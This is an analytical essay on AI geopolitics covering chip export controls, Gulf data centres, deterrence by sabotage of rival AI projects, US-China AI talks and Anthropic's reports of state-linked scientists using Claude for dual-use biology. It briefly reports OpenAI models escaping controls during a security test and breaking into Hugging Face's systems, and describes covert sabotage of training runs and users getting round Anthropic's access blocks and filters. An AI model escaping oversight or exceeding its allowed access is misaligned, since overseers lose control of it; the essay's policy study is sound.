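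The seller also has to be willing to use its leverage. According to ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access* (2026), Trump suggested that his commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, may have held back restrictions on Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting chips to China, to avoid a "blow up" with Beijing. A seller that wants good relations or revenue may depend on the buyer too.

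Besides, a buyer that sees the danger of dependence can refuse to become dependent. By January 2026 David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, was saying that China was "rejecting" Nvidia's H200 chip (Roy, 2026, *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US*). Beijing reportedly also feared hidden vulnerabilities in the chips, since they have to pass through the United States on their way to China. The dependence argument works better for countries with no prospect of making their own chips.

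### Whether bans create Chinese competitors

Huang also blames export controls for speeding up the growth of China's own chip industry. In May 2025 he called them a failure that had driven Chinese companies to domestic suppliers and led Beijing to invest heavily in a supply chain without foreign companies. He said Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to 50% in about four years, according to a Slovak report, Trend's *Podiel Nvidie na čínskom trhu za štyri roky klesol o takmer polovicu*. By October he was saying it had fallen to zero, Fortune (2025) reported. Officials in Washington seem to have accepted part of this argument. Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* describes their conclusion that H200 sales could slow China's drive for independence while America kept its lead in better chips.

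China's chip industry would have grown even without American export controls. Beijing set up a national chip investment fund in 2014 and made greater self-sufficiency an official goal in 2015, years before the first broad American controls on AI chips in October 2022. But Chinese AI companies kept buying from Nvidia as long as they could, and an industry without customers improves slowly. The controls gave Huawei customers who had nowhere else to buy chips. They probably sped up the industry's growth, though nobody can say by how much, because there is no way to observe how it would have grown without them.

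Beijing's reaction to the H200 partly supports Huang. A government that limits imports of a better chip presumably thinks, as he has argued, that they would take customers from its own manufacturers. But the limits also mean that Washington cannot slow Chinese chipmaking just by offering to sell better chips. Huang seemed to recognise this in an interview a few weeks before he resigned, when he called the American restrictions a mistake that was "hard to unwind".

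### Sales and the seller's research

Chip sales abroad bring in money that American companies can spend on developing better chips. Trump defended the H200 policy as good for jobs, manufacturing and taxpayers, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. Kessler said in a Bureau of Industry and Security statement that the policy would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". Huang puts China at about 40% of the world's technology industry, so the sums could be large.

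Nvidia's licensed sales to China are currently small, at about 2% of its $115.8 billion revenue in the quarter to October 2026. It made a net profit of $65.3 billion that quarter, so it can hardly be short of money for research. Two governments were restricting those sales, and an open market would bring in far more, but the chips would also help Chinese laboratories with their research. Selling the chips would widen America's lead only if Nvidia gained more from the money than its customers gained from them, and nobody has shown that it would.

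### Civilian users and weapons programmes

Most AI chips are used for civilian work, and a weapons programme needs only a small share of a large country's supply. Huang told Patel that China already has plenty of chips. He also said that Anthropic trained Claude Mythos Preview, a model it withheld from general release because of its hacking ability, on a fairly ordinary amount of computing power that is abundant in China. If he is right, a chip ban does little to hinder a missile laboratory, which can expect priority access to whatever chips the country has. It does more harm to the universities, hospitals and small companies that get chips last.

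This is convincing for a single weapons project but less so for the broad military advance that Amodei fears, because running millions of AI researchers at once would take an enormous number of chips. A government could requisition them from commercial data centres, whatever the buyers had promised. American officials can inspect an H200 before export much more easily than they can monitor its use in China.

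The argument also fits poorly with the one about dependence. Selling chips may give Washington some influence over China's AI industry as a whole, but the fewer chips a weapons programme needs, the less a threat to stop selling them will constrain it.

### Wide access as protection against monopoly

Some advocates of openness would accept more risk from small states and terrorists to avoid a world in which one government or a few companies control advanced AI. A state could achieve a strategic monopoly only if its rivals were far behind. If many countries had similar models, rivals could copy a new weapon or find a defence against it before its inventor could exploit it.

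Governments without leading AI companies have their own reasons to want access to advanced AI. China sponsored a 2024 resolution on AI capacity-building in developing countries, which the UN General Assembly adopted without a vote. A year later its premier, Li Qiang, warned that AI could become an exclusive game for a few countries and companies. American export controls give China an interest in saying so, but poorer countries share the complaint. Many of them complained similarly about nuclear technology and won a promise of help with its peaceful uses.

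Open-weight models are the easiest way to meet this demand, because a country can run and adapt them without anyone's permission. These models may also help defenders. In July 2026 Nvidia launched the Open Secure AI Alliance with Microsoft, IBM and others, arguing that security teams need models they can inspect and run on their own machines. Shivam (2026) points out in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* that Nvidia also profits when more people run models, because they need chips to do it.

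The obvious objection to publishing a model is that North Korea's weapons scientists can download it too. Whether wide access favours defenders depends on the weapon. A software owner may be able to fix a flaw within days, but a health ministry with the same model still needs months to develop, make and distribute a vaccine. The argument for wide access is therefore much stronger for cyberweapons than for biological weapons, where avoiding a single dominant state would mean accepting the serious danger of more states being armed.

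Access to good models may not prevent a monopoly either if the best ones stay private. The American policy of selling chips is not meant to close the gap between the two. In the H200 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security cites the need to maintain "technological superiority" and allows sales only of chips well behind the best. Preventing American dominance would require far more sharing than the Trump administration intends.

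Countries that rely on open-weight models also depend on the developers' governments. Many of the strongest of these models come from Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba. In October 2026 Beijing proposed export controls on advanced AI, and Shivam reports that the thresholds include two trillion parameters and ranking among the world's top ten models. The draft exempts weights that are already public, and officials promised quick clearance for open-source releases. Even so, a country counting on free Chinese models would now have to consider what to do if the next one needed a licence.

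### Data centres in the Gulf

The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia have money and energy but no advanced chip industry, so they are good candidates for dependence on American technology. During Trump's visit in May 2025, the UAE and the United States announced plans for a five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi, with American companies running much of the computing. The UAE promised to bring its security regulations closer to American ones and to prevent American technology from being diverted. That November the Commerce Department authorised G42, an Emirati AI company, and Humain, its Saudi counterpart, to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's advanced GB300 chips if they met security and reporting requirements.

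The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) sets out the much easier terms the UAE got in July 2026. Its government agencies can now buy advanced chips without a licence, as can eight American companies operating there, including Microsoft and OpenAI. G42 and its subsidiary Core42 have the same right until 6 April 2027, by which time they must have become American companies or applied for a new approval. Other Emirati companies have to apply, and the Bureau considers their record of compliance. The Bureau justified the change by citing the UAE's help against Iran, its export controls and its investments of more than $1 trillion in the United States. The November 2026 rule kept the licence requirement for anyone in the UAE without approval.

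The July rule goes beyond chips. It also removed the UAE from two American lists of countries that face extra restrictions, one for chemical and biological items and the other for missile technology. Sensitive items still need authorisation, but more exemptions apply, and Americans face fewer limits on supporting missile projects in the country. Washington made both AI chips and missile technology easier for the same undemocratic government to obtain, arguing that the UAE is a reliable partner.

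That judgement is harder to trust when private money is involved. The rule promises favourable treatment for chip exports involving MGX, an investment firm backed by the Emirati state. MGX had paid for a $2 billion investment in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance with a digital currency from a company linked to Trump's family, according to *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026). The payment does not prove that anyone bought the policy, but Senator Elizabeth Warren called for Lutnick to testify about the rule and its security risks.

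### The risk of seizure

A government with a large American data centre on its territory could take it by force, as Amodei warns. It would get the chips, and perhaps the weights of any frontier model running there, if the operator had not protected the weights or could not erase them in time. It could also quietly order local staff to give its security service access to the machines.

Supporters of the Gulf deals can answer that Washington would respond to this by stopping new chips, software updates and technical help, and that the UAE would endanger a military partnership it relies on against Iran. In ordinary times, that should be enough to deter a ruler. But the deterrent is weakest in the case that Amodei and Aschenbrenner consider most dangerous, where rulers expect AI to determine the balance of power within a few years. The chips they already had would remain useful for about that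 long, and a ruler who expected a lasting advantage from them would not care much about losing later shipments.

The Emirati government has little need to seize chips, because the July 2026 rule lets even its defence ministry buy them without a licence. It would gain more by seizing the American companies' models. Those companies could keep the weights of their most capable models out of the region, but their Gulf customers would then get weaker or slower service.

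Governments could also limit how much of a company's computing power sits in any one authoritarian state. The AI Diffusion Rule set a similar cap, at 7% for companies with the broadest authorisation. A state that seized 7% of a company's chips could not overtake the company, which would keep the other 93%, but it might have enough to run many copies of a stolen model for weapons research.

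## The case for deterrence and negotiated limits

Some analysts think that no policy can keep advanced AI from a great power for long. Sebastian Mallaby of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, supported chip controls in January 2023, when he thought it plausible that they would deny China frontier AI. He told The Wire China that he now argues the controls failed. According to *For AI Safety, It's Time to Align With China*, Financial Radars' summary of one of his articles, he found Chinese companies renting data centres abroad, combining older chips and quickly copying American advances. If China will have powerful models whatever anyone does, other governments can only influence how it uses them, through threats or agreements.

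The best-known proposal based on threats is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), which Hendrycks and colleagues published in March 2025. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the form of nuclear deterrence between the United States and the Soviet Union. Under MAIM, if one country tried to use AI to dominate the others, they would sabotage the attempt.

### How Mutual Assured AI Malfunction works

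The trigger is a rival's project that looks likely to leave everyone else far behind. Hendrycks and colleagues worry most about an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems take over AI research completely and each generation designs the next. They imagine one AI researcher that works at 100 times human speed, copied 10,000 times. Even if research became only ten times faster than it is today, a decade of progress would take a year.

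The owner of such a project might keep control of the resulting AI and gain a strategic monopoly, or might lose control of it and endanger everybody. A threatened government has a reason to stop the project in either case, so it does not need to know which will happen.

A state trying to stop a rival's AI project could start with espionage, reading the messages and hacking the phones of a developer's staff. It could then turn to covert sabotage, using insiders or hackers to corrupt the training so that the finished model performs poorly, or to make the chips fail more often. After that come open cyberattacks on a data centre or its power plant, then missile strikes, and finally threats against targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues think missiles would probably be unnecessary. They cite as a precedent Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium enrichment plant.

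Proponents of mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) claim that it already describes the relationship between the AI superpowers, because attacking a data centre is much easier than protecting one. No existing defence can reliably protect a building above ground from hypersonic missiles. Building a data centre underground would take three to five times as long and could bring the cost to several hundred billion dollars, and rivals could still recruit its staff, hack it or sabotage it during construction. MAIM needs no treaty, because governments only have to recognise the situation they are in. The likely result is a stalemate that postpones superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental work.

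This stalemate could still break down, so Hendrycks and colleagues propose several ways to maintain it:

- Each government makes clear what it would do and in what order, so that nobody mistakes a limited cyberattack for the start of a war.
- Governments agree not to fortify their data centres. The United States and the Soviet Union did something similar in 1972, when they limited missile defences so that both would stay vulnerable.
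- Companies build large data centres far from cities.
- Inspections help rivals to tell a dangerous project from a data centre that merely runs chatbots.
- Governments keep large stocks of chips away from reckless regimes, which might not respond to threats.

The last measure belongs to a separate part of their strategy, nonproliferation, which means denying others the technology altogether. They reserve this for terrorists and small pariah states, and want governments to keep AI chips from these groups the way they guard enriched uranium. They rely on deterrence against China.

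A great power could use a frontier model to design better missiles, or to help a secret biological weapons programme, without coming close to a strategic monopoly. Its rivals would then have no reason under MAIM to attack its data centres. Even if the threat of attack worked perfectly, it would prevent few of the weapons that an authoritarian state might want to build.

### Whether the threat would work

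Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, three researchers at the RAND Corporation, are among those who have published critiques of MAIM. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, draws on critics at RAND and elsewhere to set out the arguments on both sides. Delaney works at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. He assumes for simplicity that the United States leads and China does the sabotaging, and reduces MAIM to three claims:

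1. China will expect to lose almost all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence.
2. If so, China will sabotage American AI development, delaying it by at least six months.
3. The United States will then back down rather than risk a world war.

Delaney gives the first claim a probability of about 70%, and the second and third about 60% each, assuming that the earlier ones hold. The probability that all three hold is then 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 25%. These are one person's guesses, but MAIM depends on all three claims, and even someone who gave each one 80% would put the combined probability at only about 50%.

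One difficulty is that AI has no obvious red line. Unlike a nuclear strike, which is a distinct event, an AI company's training runs can grow a little at a time, and no single step may seem worth a confrontation. Delaney replies that vague threats can also deter. NATO has never said exactly what a Russian aircraft must do to get shot down, but Russia is presumably more careful than it would be if it knew NATO would not respond.

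But while NATO can see the aircraft, China would have to judge from outside how close an American company was to automating its own research. Delaney expects Chinese spies to follow the technical work fairly well, because American companies are poorly protected. Predicting what a new technology will do is harder, and he notes that many influential people in China doubt that today's kind of model can lead to superintelligence. If the Chinese government shares that doubt, it has little reason to risk a war over an American company's progress.

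Deterrence also requires the target to suspect sabotage. Hendrycks and colleagues see an advantage in covert sabotage because training runs often go wrong for innocent reasons, so an attack may cause little diplomatic trouble. But a government that blames bad luck will tell its engineers to try again, so the attack may delay the project without deterring the government.

Developers could also make their projects harder to hit by spreading the training over many sites or moving it underground. Delaney answers that AI computing is still very concentrated, and that hardening it would delay the leader, giving rivals time to catch up. This answer is reasonable for now, but it would weaken if companies learned to train their best models across many smaller data centres.

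MAIM also conflicts with efforts to prevent model theft. It works best if rivals can easily get into each other's AI companies, and Delaney notes that a supporter might advise those companies against the highest level of cybersecurity. But a company that leaves itself open to Chinese spies is probably open to North Korean ones too. Hendrycks and colleagues want model weights strongly protected from pariah states, but that protection would probably also make sabotage by great powers more difficult.

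The most serious problem is escalation. Under nuclear deterrence, a country threatens to retaliate if attacked, but MAIM requires it to strike first, perhaps at a private company on the territory of a nuclear power. Delaney points out that governments already treat cyberattacks as fairly normal, but that missile strikes on a rival's civilian AI projects are far outside accepted behaviour. Washington might retaliate fiercely, or it might ignore China's warnings, since many of China's past "final warnings" came to little.

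AI data centres may already have been attacked in wartime. In a newspaper column, *The AI accord leaves weapons out*, Mahmood (2026) says that Ukrainian drones considerably damaged three data centres belonging to Yandex, a Russian technology company, but he gives no source. Even if he is right, the attacks are weak evidence of what China or the United States would do in peacetime, because Russia and Ukraine were already at war.

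An essay in Lawfare warns, as Aschenbrenner does, that a country falling behind would be tempted to attack the leader. Hendrycks and colleagues expect fear of such an attack to restrain the leader. But the same fear could make the leader hurry or hide its work, which would make war more likely. Espionage and hacking seem plausible even if MAIM as a whole does not, but it is much less likely that they would hold back a determined great power for years.

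### The talks between Washington and Beijing

Negotiation avoids some of these dangers, and the two governments have begun to talk. In September 2026, when Xi Jinping visited the White House, he and Trump agreed to set up a regular dialogue and a channel for warning each other about serious AI incidents. Two months earlier, OpenAI's models had escaped their controls during a security test and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

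The US and China describe the talks in different terms. The White House said the leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Chinese state media kept to "artificial intelligence". Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) uses that term in reporting Xi's remarks about the technology's risks at a later meeting. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, who leads the American side, said in November that he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. He also wanted to prevent "a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

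Chinese state media put more weight on equal treatment. The Global Times commentary *US should not view AI devt through lens of 'hegemonic preservation'* accepts that both countries could learn from Cold War arms control and suggests starting with incident reports and tests for AI agents that exceed their permissions. It also warns that Washington could use the language of arms control to make its technological lead permanent.

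Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent told CNBC afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions made by AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) also cites a report from Xinhua, China's state news agency, that Xi said more generally that the two countries should keep AI under human control. Bessent's wording is also ambiguous, because a rule about all military decisions would cover far more than one about major actions.

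In 2024 the United States and China made a narrower promise, agreeing that a human, not an AI, would make any decision to use nuclear weapons. Before the presidents' May 2026 summit, McGuire, a former White House official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, wrote in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that this was probably the only military use of AI that both countries would willingly restrict. If Bessent's account is accurate, the two presidents have since gone further, at least in words.

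By late November, there was little sign of how any of this would work. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that public statements did not specify who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after a warning. In the week of the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to advanced chips, and two Chinese ministries objected, according to the Global Times account of the meeting. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reported that the presidents expected to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

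Lonergan (2026) points out in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* that the arrangements are not arms control, because they include no means of enforcement or verification. Trump may not want them to become arms control. At the United Nations in September, he rejected any "globalist scheme to control" AI, according to Business Standard's *Trump backs unregulated AI to beat China* (2026).

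Talks without binding limits may still be useful. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* objects to treating a dialogue about reducing risks as a negotiation over limits on each country's models. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, did not expect a treaty but wanted the two governments to start discussing how to slow AI development. A warning that an AI agent has escaped would be useful even if the two countries agreed on nothing else, much as a hotline between capitals is useful without a treaty. Such a warning would not limit what either country's weapons laboratories do.

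### Whether Washington should extend its lead first

McGuire thinks the United States should talk to China but that it is too early for a binding agreement. He estimates that China was only eight months behind in AI in the spring of 2026, and he thinks it believed it could catch up. He argues that a government in that position will not accept limits that stop it from catching up. He wants Washington to close the loopholes in its export controls, which he thinks could extend the American lead to "eighteen or twenty-four" months. China might then conclude that it could not win and that it would get a better deal by negotiating sooner.

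This argument has changed as others have repeated it. Mahmood's column attributes to "US policymakers" the belief that America must extend its lead *by* up to two years before negotiating. McGuire, who no longer works for the government, proposed a total lead of up to two years. The Trump administration was meanwhile approving sales of H200 chips to China, which is hard to reconcile with his plan. Anthropic hopes for a similar lead, though mainly for other reasons.

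The lead probably could not grow that much. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts China six to seven months behind, and estimates that it would be thirteen to fourteen months behind if it could not follow American laboratories by means such as copying their models and using methods they had already proven. Stopping all of that would be extremely difficult, and the gap would still be several months short of McGuire's lower figure. He expects tighter chip controls to make up much of the difference, since by his account China will make only about 2% as much AI computing power in 2026 as American companies.

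McGuire's plan also fits badly with MAIM. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a superpower will sabotage a rival that seems about to gain a large lead in AI, rather than accept the disadvantage. McGuire expects the same disadvantage to make China negotiate. Both reactions are possible, but a government is more likely to negotiate from a weak position if it thinks it can survive a bad deal. The Soviet Union could accept an unfavourable missile treaty in 1987 because it still had thousands of nuclear weapons to protect it. China's nuclear weapons would give it similar protection only if American AI could not overcome them.

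An essay from LawAI, a legal research institute, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. It argues that countries are less willing to race when they are roughly equal, because each has a real chance of losing. Suppose that a country would gain W by winning and suffer harm L by losing, and that it expects to win with probability p. Racing is then worth pW − (1 − p)L. If p is close to 1, L hardly matters, but if p is one half, L counts as much as W. A country that fears losing more than it wants to win should then prefer a deal. By this reasoning, a longer American lead would make China more eager to negotiate and the United States less so.

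China's leaders may also refuse to accept second place permanently. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) thinks they will refuse, and so wants Washington to be ready to threaten "throttling" to encourage a deal under which both countries slow down, rather than to secure a permanent American lead.

The United States might be able to slow its AI research without waiting for other countries to do the same. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US slow AI R&D and keep its lead over China?*, argues that America's real advantage is having about nine times as much AI computing power as China, not a research lead of a few months, so it could slow its research while continuing to use AI widely. ChinaTalk reaches a similar conclusion on the grounds that Chinese laboratories learn so much from American ones that they would slow down too. These arguments weaken the case for extending the lead before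 taking any precautions, though neither offers a way to restrain China's use of the models it has.

### Whether arms treaties come only between equals

To support his plan, McGuire writes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *How to Reach an AI Arms Control Deal With China* that every bilateral treaty on strategic arms came about either when the two countries were already at overall parity or when one of them had concluded that it could not win and accepted a disadvantage to avoid a worse one. Mahmood shortens this to the claim that arms control has succeeded "only between equals".

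Several American treaties with Moscow fit McGuire's version well. SALT II, START and New START set the same limits on delivery systems for both sides. SALT I let the Soviet Union keep more missiles but did not limit the number of warheads per missile, where the Americans were ahead. His main example of a country accepting a disadvantage is the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987. The Soviet Union eliminated 1,846 missiles and the United States 846, after the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev decided that his country could not afford to continue the arms race.

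The United States had more than six times as many nuclear warheads as the Soviet Union when they signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty in 1963, so the treaty fits less well among the treaties between equals, where McGuire places it. It bound both countries equally but still allowed them to test underground, so neither had to stop developing new weapons. This suggests that unequal powers can agree on a limit if it lets their main programmes continue.

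The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 is a clearer exception to the idea that only equals make arms treaties. It limited the total tonnage of battleships in the ratio 5:5:3 for the United States, Britain and Japan, and gave France and Italy still smaller shares. It had five parties, so it falls outside McGuire's claim about bilateral treaties, but it disproves Mahmood's shorter claim. Japan partly fits McGuire's second category, because its navy minister knew the country could not outbuild the United States. In return, the Americans and British also promised Japan not to build new fortifications on many of their islands in the western Pacific.

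Britain is the harder case for McGuire. It had been the world's leading naval power for over a century, but it accepted equality with the United States under the treaty because the Americans had the money to overtake it and a race would have been ruinous. A leader can therefore give up its advantage by agreement if it expects to lose that advantage anyway. American officials who thought China would soon catch up in AI might reason the same way.

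Japan came to resent its lower ratio under the treaty, announced in 1934 that it would withdraw, and was free of the limits by the end of 1936. An article in War on the Rocks, a national security publication, argues that the political conditions that made the treaty possible are missing today, because Chinese and Russian leaders think they can become secure by building up their weapons. An unequal agreement on AI might similarly hold only until the weaker country thought it could do better without it.

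Inequality between the United States and China is still a serious obstacle to a deal. The Carnegie Endowment (2020) compared about 3,800 active American nuclear warheads with possibly fewer than 300 operational Chinese ones. It concluded that a treaty limiting nuclear weapons alone was practically impossible, because China would accept only parity and the United States would reject it. McGuire adds that Chinese military strategists regard arms control as a way for great powers to protect their advantages. The history supports his view that a large gap makes agreement harder, but it does not show that Washington has to widen the gap first.

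### What an AI agreement could verify

Inspectors could check an agreement on battleships fairly easily by counting and measuring the ships. But according to R Street's *AI Dialogue with China*, parameter count is a poor guide to what an AI model can do, and a research programme that obeys a treaty looks the same as one that breaks it. The American defence policy institute NIPP (2026) likewise calls it a mistake to treat AI as a class of weapons that governments can count and cap. It sees AI as a general-purpose technology and says countries compete over its industrial inputs.

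Some of those inputs can be counted, however. Lamberth and Scharre (2023), in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, think that agreements on AI would be difficult but might be feasible in some cases, and they look to hardware as one possible basis. The prospects depend heavily on what an agreement tries to limit:

| Subject of the limit | How inspectors might check it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
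| Advanced chips | Sales records, inventories and visits | Smuggled or secretly made chips |
| Large data centres | Satellite images, power use and cameras | The same building can serve many purposes |
| Large training runs | Chip logs and inspection of code | Secrecy, and methods that need less compute |
| Use of a model in a weapons laboratory | No practical method | Small, secret and easily mistaken for ordinary research |

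Chips are the nearest equivalent to naval tonnage. Few companies can make the best ones, and a frontier model needs enormous numbers of them. Hendrycks and colleagues cite a correlation of over 95% between the compute used to train a model and its performance on standard tests. They suggest that sellers record every chip transfer and that tamper-evident cameras monitor the chips in declared data centres. Satellites could look for undeclared data centres. Large ones are hard to hide because they need a great deal of electricity and cooling.

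Counting the chips does not reveal what they are being used for, since the same data centre can answer customers' questions one month and train a new model the next. To enforce a limit on training, inspectors would need to know how many chips had been used together and for how long, and they might need to examine the code. Companies and governments would fear that inspections could expose trade and military secrets. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine an AI inspector that examines the code on site and reports only whether the developer is keeping to the agreement. They call this speculative, and both countries would have to trust the inspector. The limit would also need regular revision, since developers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less compute.

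McGuire thinks any agreement with China would be impossible to verify. He expects a large American lead to help make up for this, because Beijing would fear that superior American models would catch it cheating. That might give the United States some confidence that China was complying, but it would not reassure China that the United States was complying too.

Nobody has a good way to verify how a state uses a model it already has. A team of weapons scientists might need only a modest number of chips and could receive the model's weights on a few portable drives. Much of their use of the model, such as writing software, summarising papers and analysing data, would look like ordinary science. To tell the difference, inspectors would have to enter secret laboratories and read the scientists' questions, which no nuclear power is likely to allow. Looking for signs of the weapon itself, such as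 nuclear material or missile tests, would usually be easier. Biological weapons leave fewer such signs, and the treaty that bans them has no inspectors.

The promise to keep humans in charge of military decisions is also hard to verify. A drone that requires an officer's approval looks identical to one that doesn't, and a software update can quickly turn one into the other.

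## How much AI adds to a state's biological and chemical weapons work

A company that runs an AI model can sometimes see what a government laboratory asks it, which inspectors may never see. In September 2026 Anthropic published five cases in which scientists had used its Claude models for research that could help a biological weapons programme. As far as the company knows, no other firm had published such evidence. The cases give some idea of what state-linked researchers want from AI, but much less idea of how much it helps them.

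### Five cases from Anthropic's records

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes five cases, all involving working scientists who had bypassed the blocks on using Claude in certain countries. Three cases concerned viruses and two toxins, which are poisons made by living things. The company withheld the names of the countries and institutions.

| Research | Link to a state | What Claude did |
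|---|---|---|
| Grant application for work that could make a virus more harmful | Military research institute | Nothing at first, because a filter blocked the requests; later edited research write-ups |
| Experiments on a virus with pandemic potential | None specified, though the institution seemed credible | Helped to plan studies, analyse data and edit text over several weeks |
| Grant application on a family of dangerous viruses | State-associated laboratory | Drafted the whole application in about an hour |
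| Catalogue of animal toxins, with software to optimise them | State-supported programme | Helped to develop both |
| Redesign of toxins by computer | National research programme | Helped with several projects and their progress reports |

This help was mostly planning, analysis and writing. In the second case, the researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude, but Anthropic's filters had restricted the work to the company's weakest models. Anthropic judged that the help was mainly clerical and that a stronger model would have helped much more.

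In the third case, Opus 5, a far stronger model, supplied the central hypothesis, the experimental design, the statistics and the contingency plans. This work would normally take an experienced scientist far longer than an hour. But a government that has already decided to build a weapon does not need a grant application, so time saved writing one matters less than time saved in the laboratory.

The toxin cases came closest to research, since Claude helped create the tools as well as the paperwork. Anthropic's filters mostly let this work through. The company had designed them to keep novices away from known weapons, but these users were specialists working on new compounds with plausible medical uses.

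Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity associated with what it calls "adversarial state institutions". It found roughly 35 separate research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science and some with notable dual-use potential. It did not publish how many had that potential, how many institutions it covered or how it decided which institutions were adversarial. The search shows that scientists at such institutions use Claude fairly routinely, but not what share of their work might concern weapons.

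Anthropic presents the cases as evidence that state-linked researchers want its models for dual-use work. It explicitly says they are not evidence of an imminent threat, and it does not claim that any of the scientists intended harm or produced a weapon. Jacob Klein, its head of threat intelligence, told the New York Times that the company did not know whether the research at the military institute "was meant to be weaponised" (Volz, *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*).

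Anthropic's admission that it "cannot concretely demonstrate" use in real weapons development was about laboratory evaluations of its models. Some coverage, including CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*, applied it to the five cases. Anthropic's doubts about those cases concern the scientists' purposes.

No outside body has publicly confirmed the cases, which would be hard to check without the names. Two former US officials, Andrew Weber and Susan Monarez, read the report before its release, but that is not the same as examining the company's records. Weber told Volz that the cases were "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using AI, a much stronger claim than Anthropic's own. The cases also support Anthropic's argument for denying frontier models to China, which gives it an interest in their being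 believed. However, the company admitted that one group regained access within days of being banned, which reflects poorly on its safeguards.

### Weapons research or ordinary science

Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, warns against treating the cases as evidence of a secret weapons programme. He told Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, that all the pathogens already cause disease in parts of the world, so studying them is not suspicious in itself. The American military also pays for research on infectious diseases, to protect its troops. To judge whether a project belonged to a weapons programme, Koblentz would want to know the researcher's publications, the institution's funding and whether the country had an active programme.

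Kristian Andersen, a virologist at Scripps Research, went further in an interview with the journal Science. He said that many of the experiments, perhaps all, are basic biology, according to a Greek account of the interview, Dnews' *Μπορεί η AI να βοηθήσει στη δημιουργία βιολογικών όπλων;*. Researchers often study mutations that have already appeared in nature, partly to learn how a virus causes disease and how to treat it.

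Simon Wain-Hobson, a longstanding critic of risky virus research, finds this complacent. In *Anthropic Park 2*, he points out that the users in all five cases tried to hide their identities and get round the company's restrictions, which is not how he expects conscientious researchers to behave.

But any scientist in a blocked country, including one working on a cancer drug, has to disguise their location to use Claude. An unnamed biosecurity expert told Gounder that the cases are consistent with legitimate researchers wanting the same tools as their American and European colleagues. Disguising a location is therefore weak evidence that a scientist works on weapons.

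In one of the toxin cases, Anthropic reports, the researcher told Claude to keep the identity of the toxins vague in official progress reports. In the other, international compliance assessments had already raised concerns about the country's work on that class of toxins and its use of AI for weapons. Scientists may be vague only to protect unpublished results, and a government under suspicion can also fund legitimate painkiller research. Still, both details are the kind of context Koblentz asks for, and they are more troubling than a disguised location.

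The scientists may not know what their work is for. Anthropic notes that the Soviet programme employed thousands of researchers, most of whom thought they were doing basic or defensive science. Those researchers' conversations with an AI model would have looked innocent because they didn't know they were helping to develop weapons.

A state trying to hide a weapons programme would also have good reason to avoid Claude, because its questions would go to an American company that may read them and inform the US government, as Anthropic did in some of these cases. A careful state would run an open-weight model on its own computers instead. The known cases therefore probably include few of the most serious programmes, if any exist, and a disproportionate number of scientists who had less to hide.

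Even if every project had served a weapons programme, that would not show that AI helped it much. Wain-Hobson reproduces remarks in which Marc Eloit, a retired Institut Pasteur virologist, said he had seen no example in the report of work that, in substance, scientists "couldn't have achieved without AI". But Eloit thought AI made such work possible for more people, and he saw a very real danger that it would find new ways to make viruses more harmful. Measuring how much AI adds requires comparing people who have it with people who don't.

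### What controlled tests have found

Controlled tests have mostly used novices, and the results depend heavily on whether the work is done on a computer or in a laboratory. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes trials in which participants had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a hypothetical biological weapon. Biodefence experts gave much higher marks to participants who could use Claude without its safeguards than to those who had only the internet, and the Claude users' plans had fewer critical failures.

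AI also helped novices solve computer-based biology problems. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to AI models raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, roughly a fourfold increase in the odds of a right answer. The one exception was a test that required long answers about virology, where novices scored 0.58 without AI and 0.53 with it, a difference that was not statistically significant.

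The best evidence about laboratory work comes from Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biology. The trial's funders included the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI companies, which have an interest in the result, but the funders had no authority over the trial's design.

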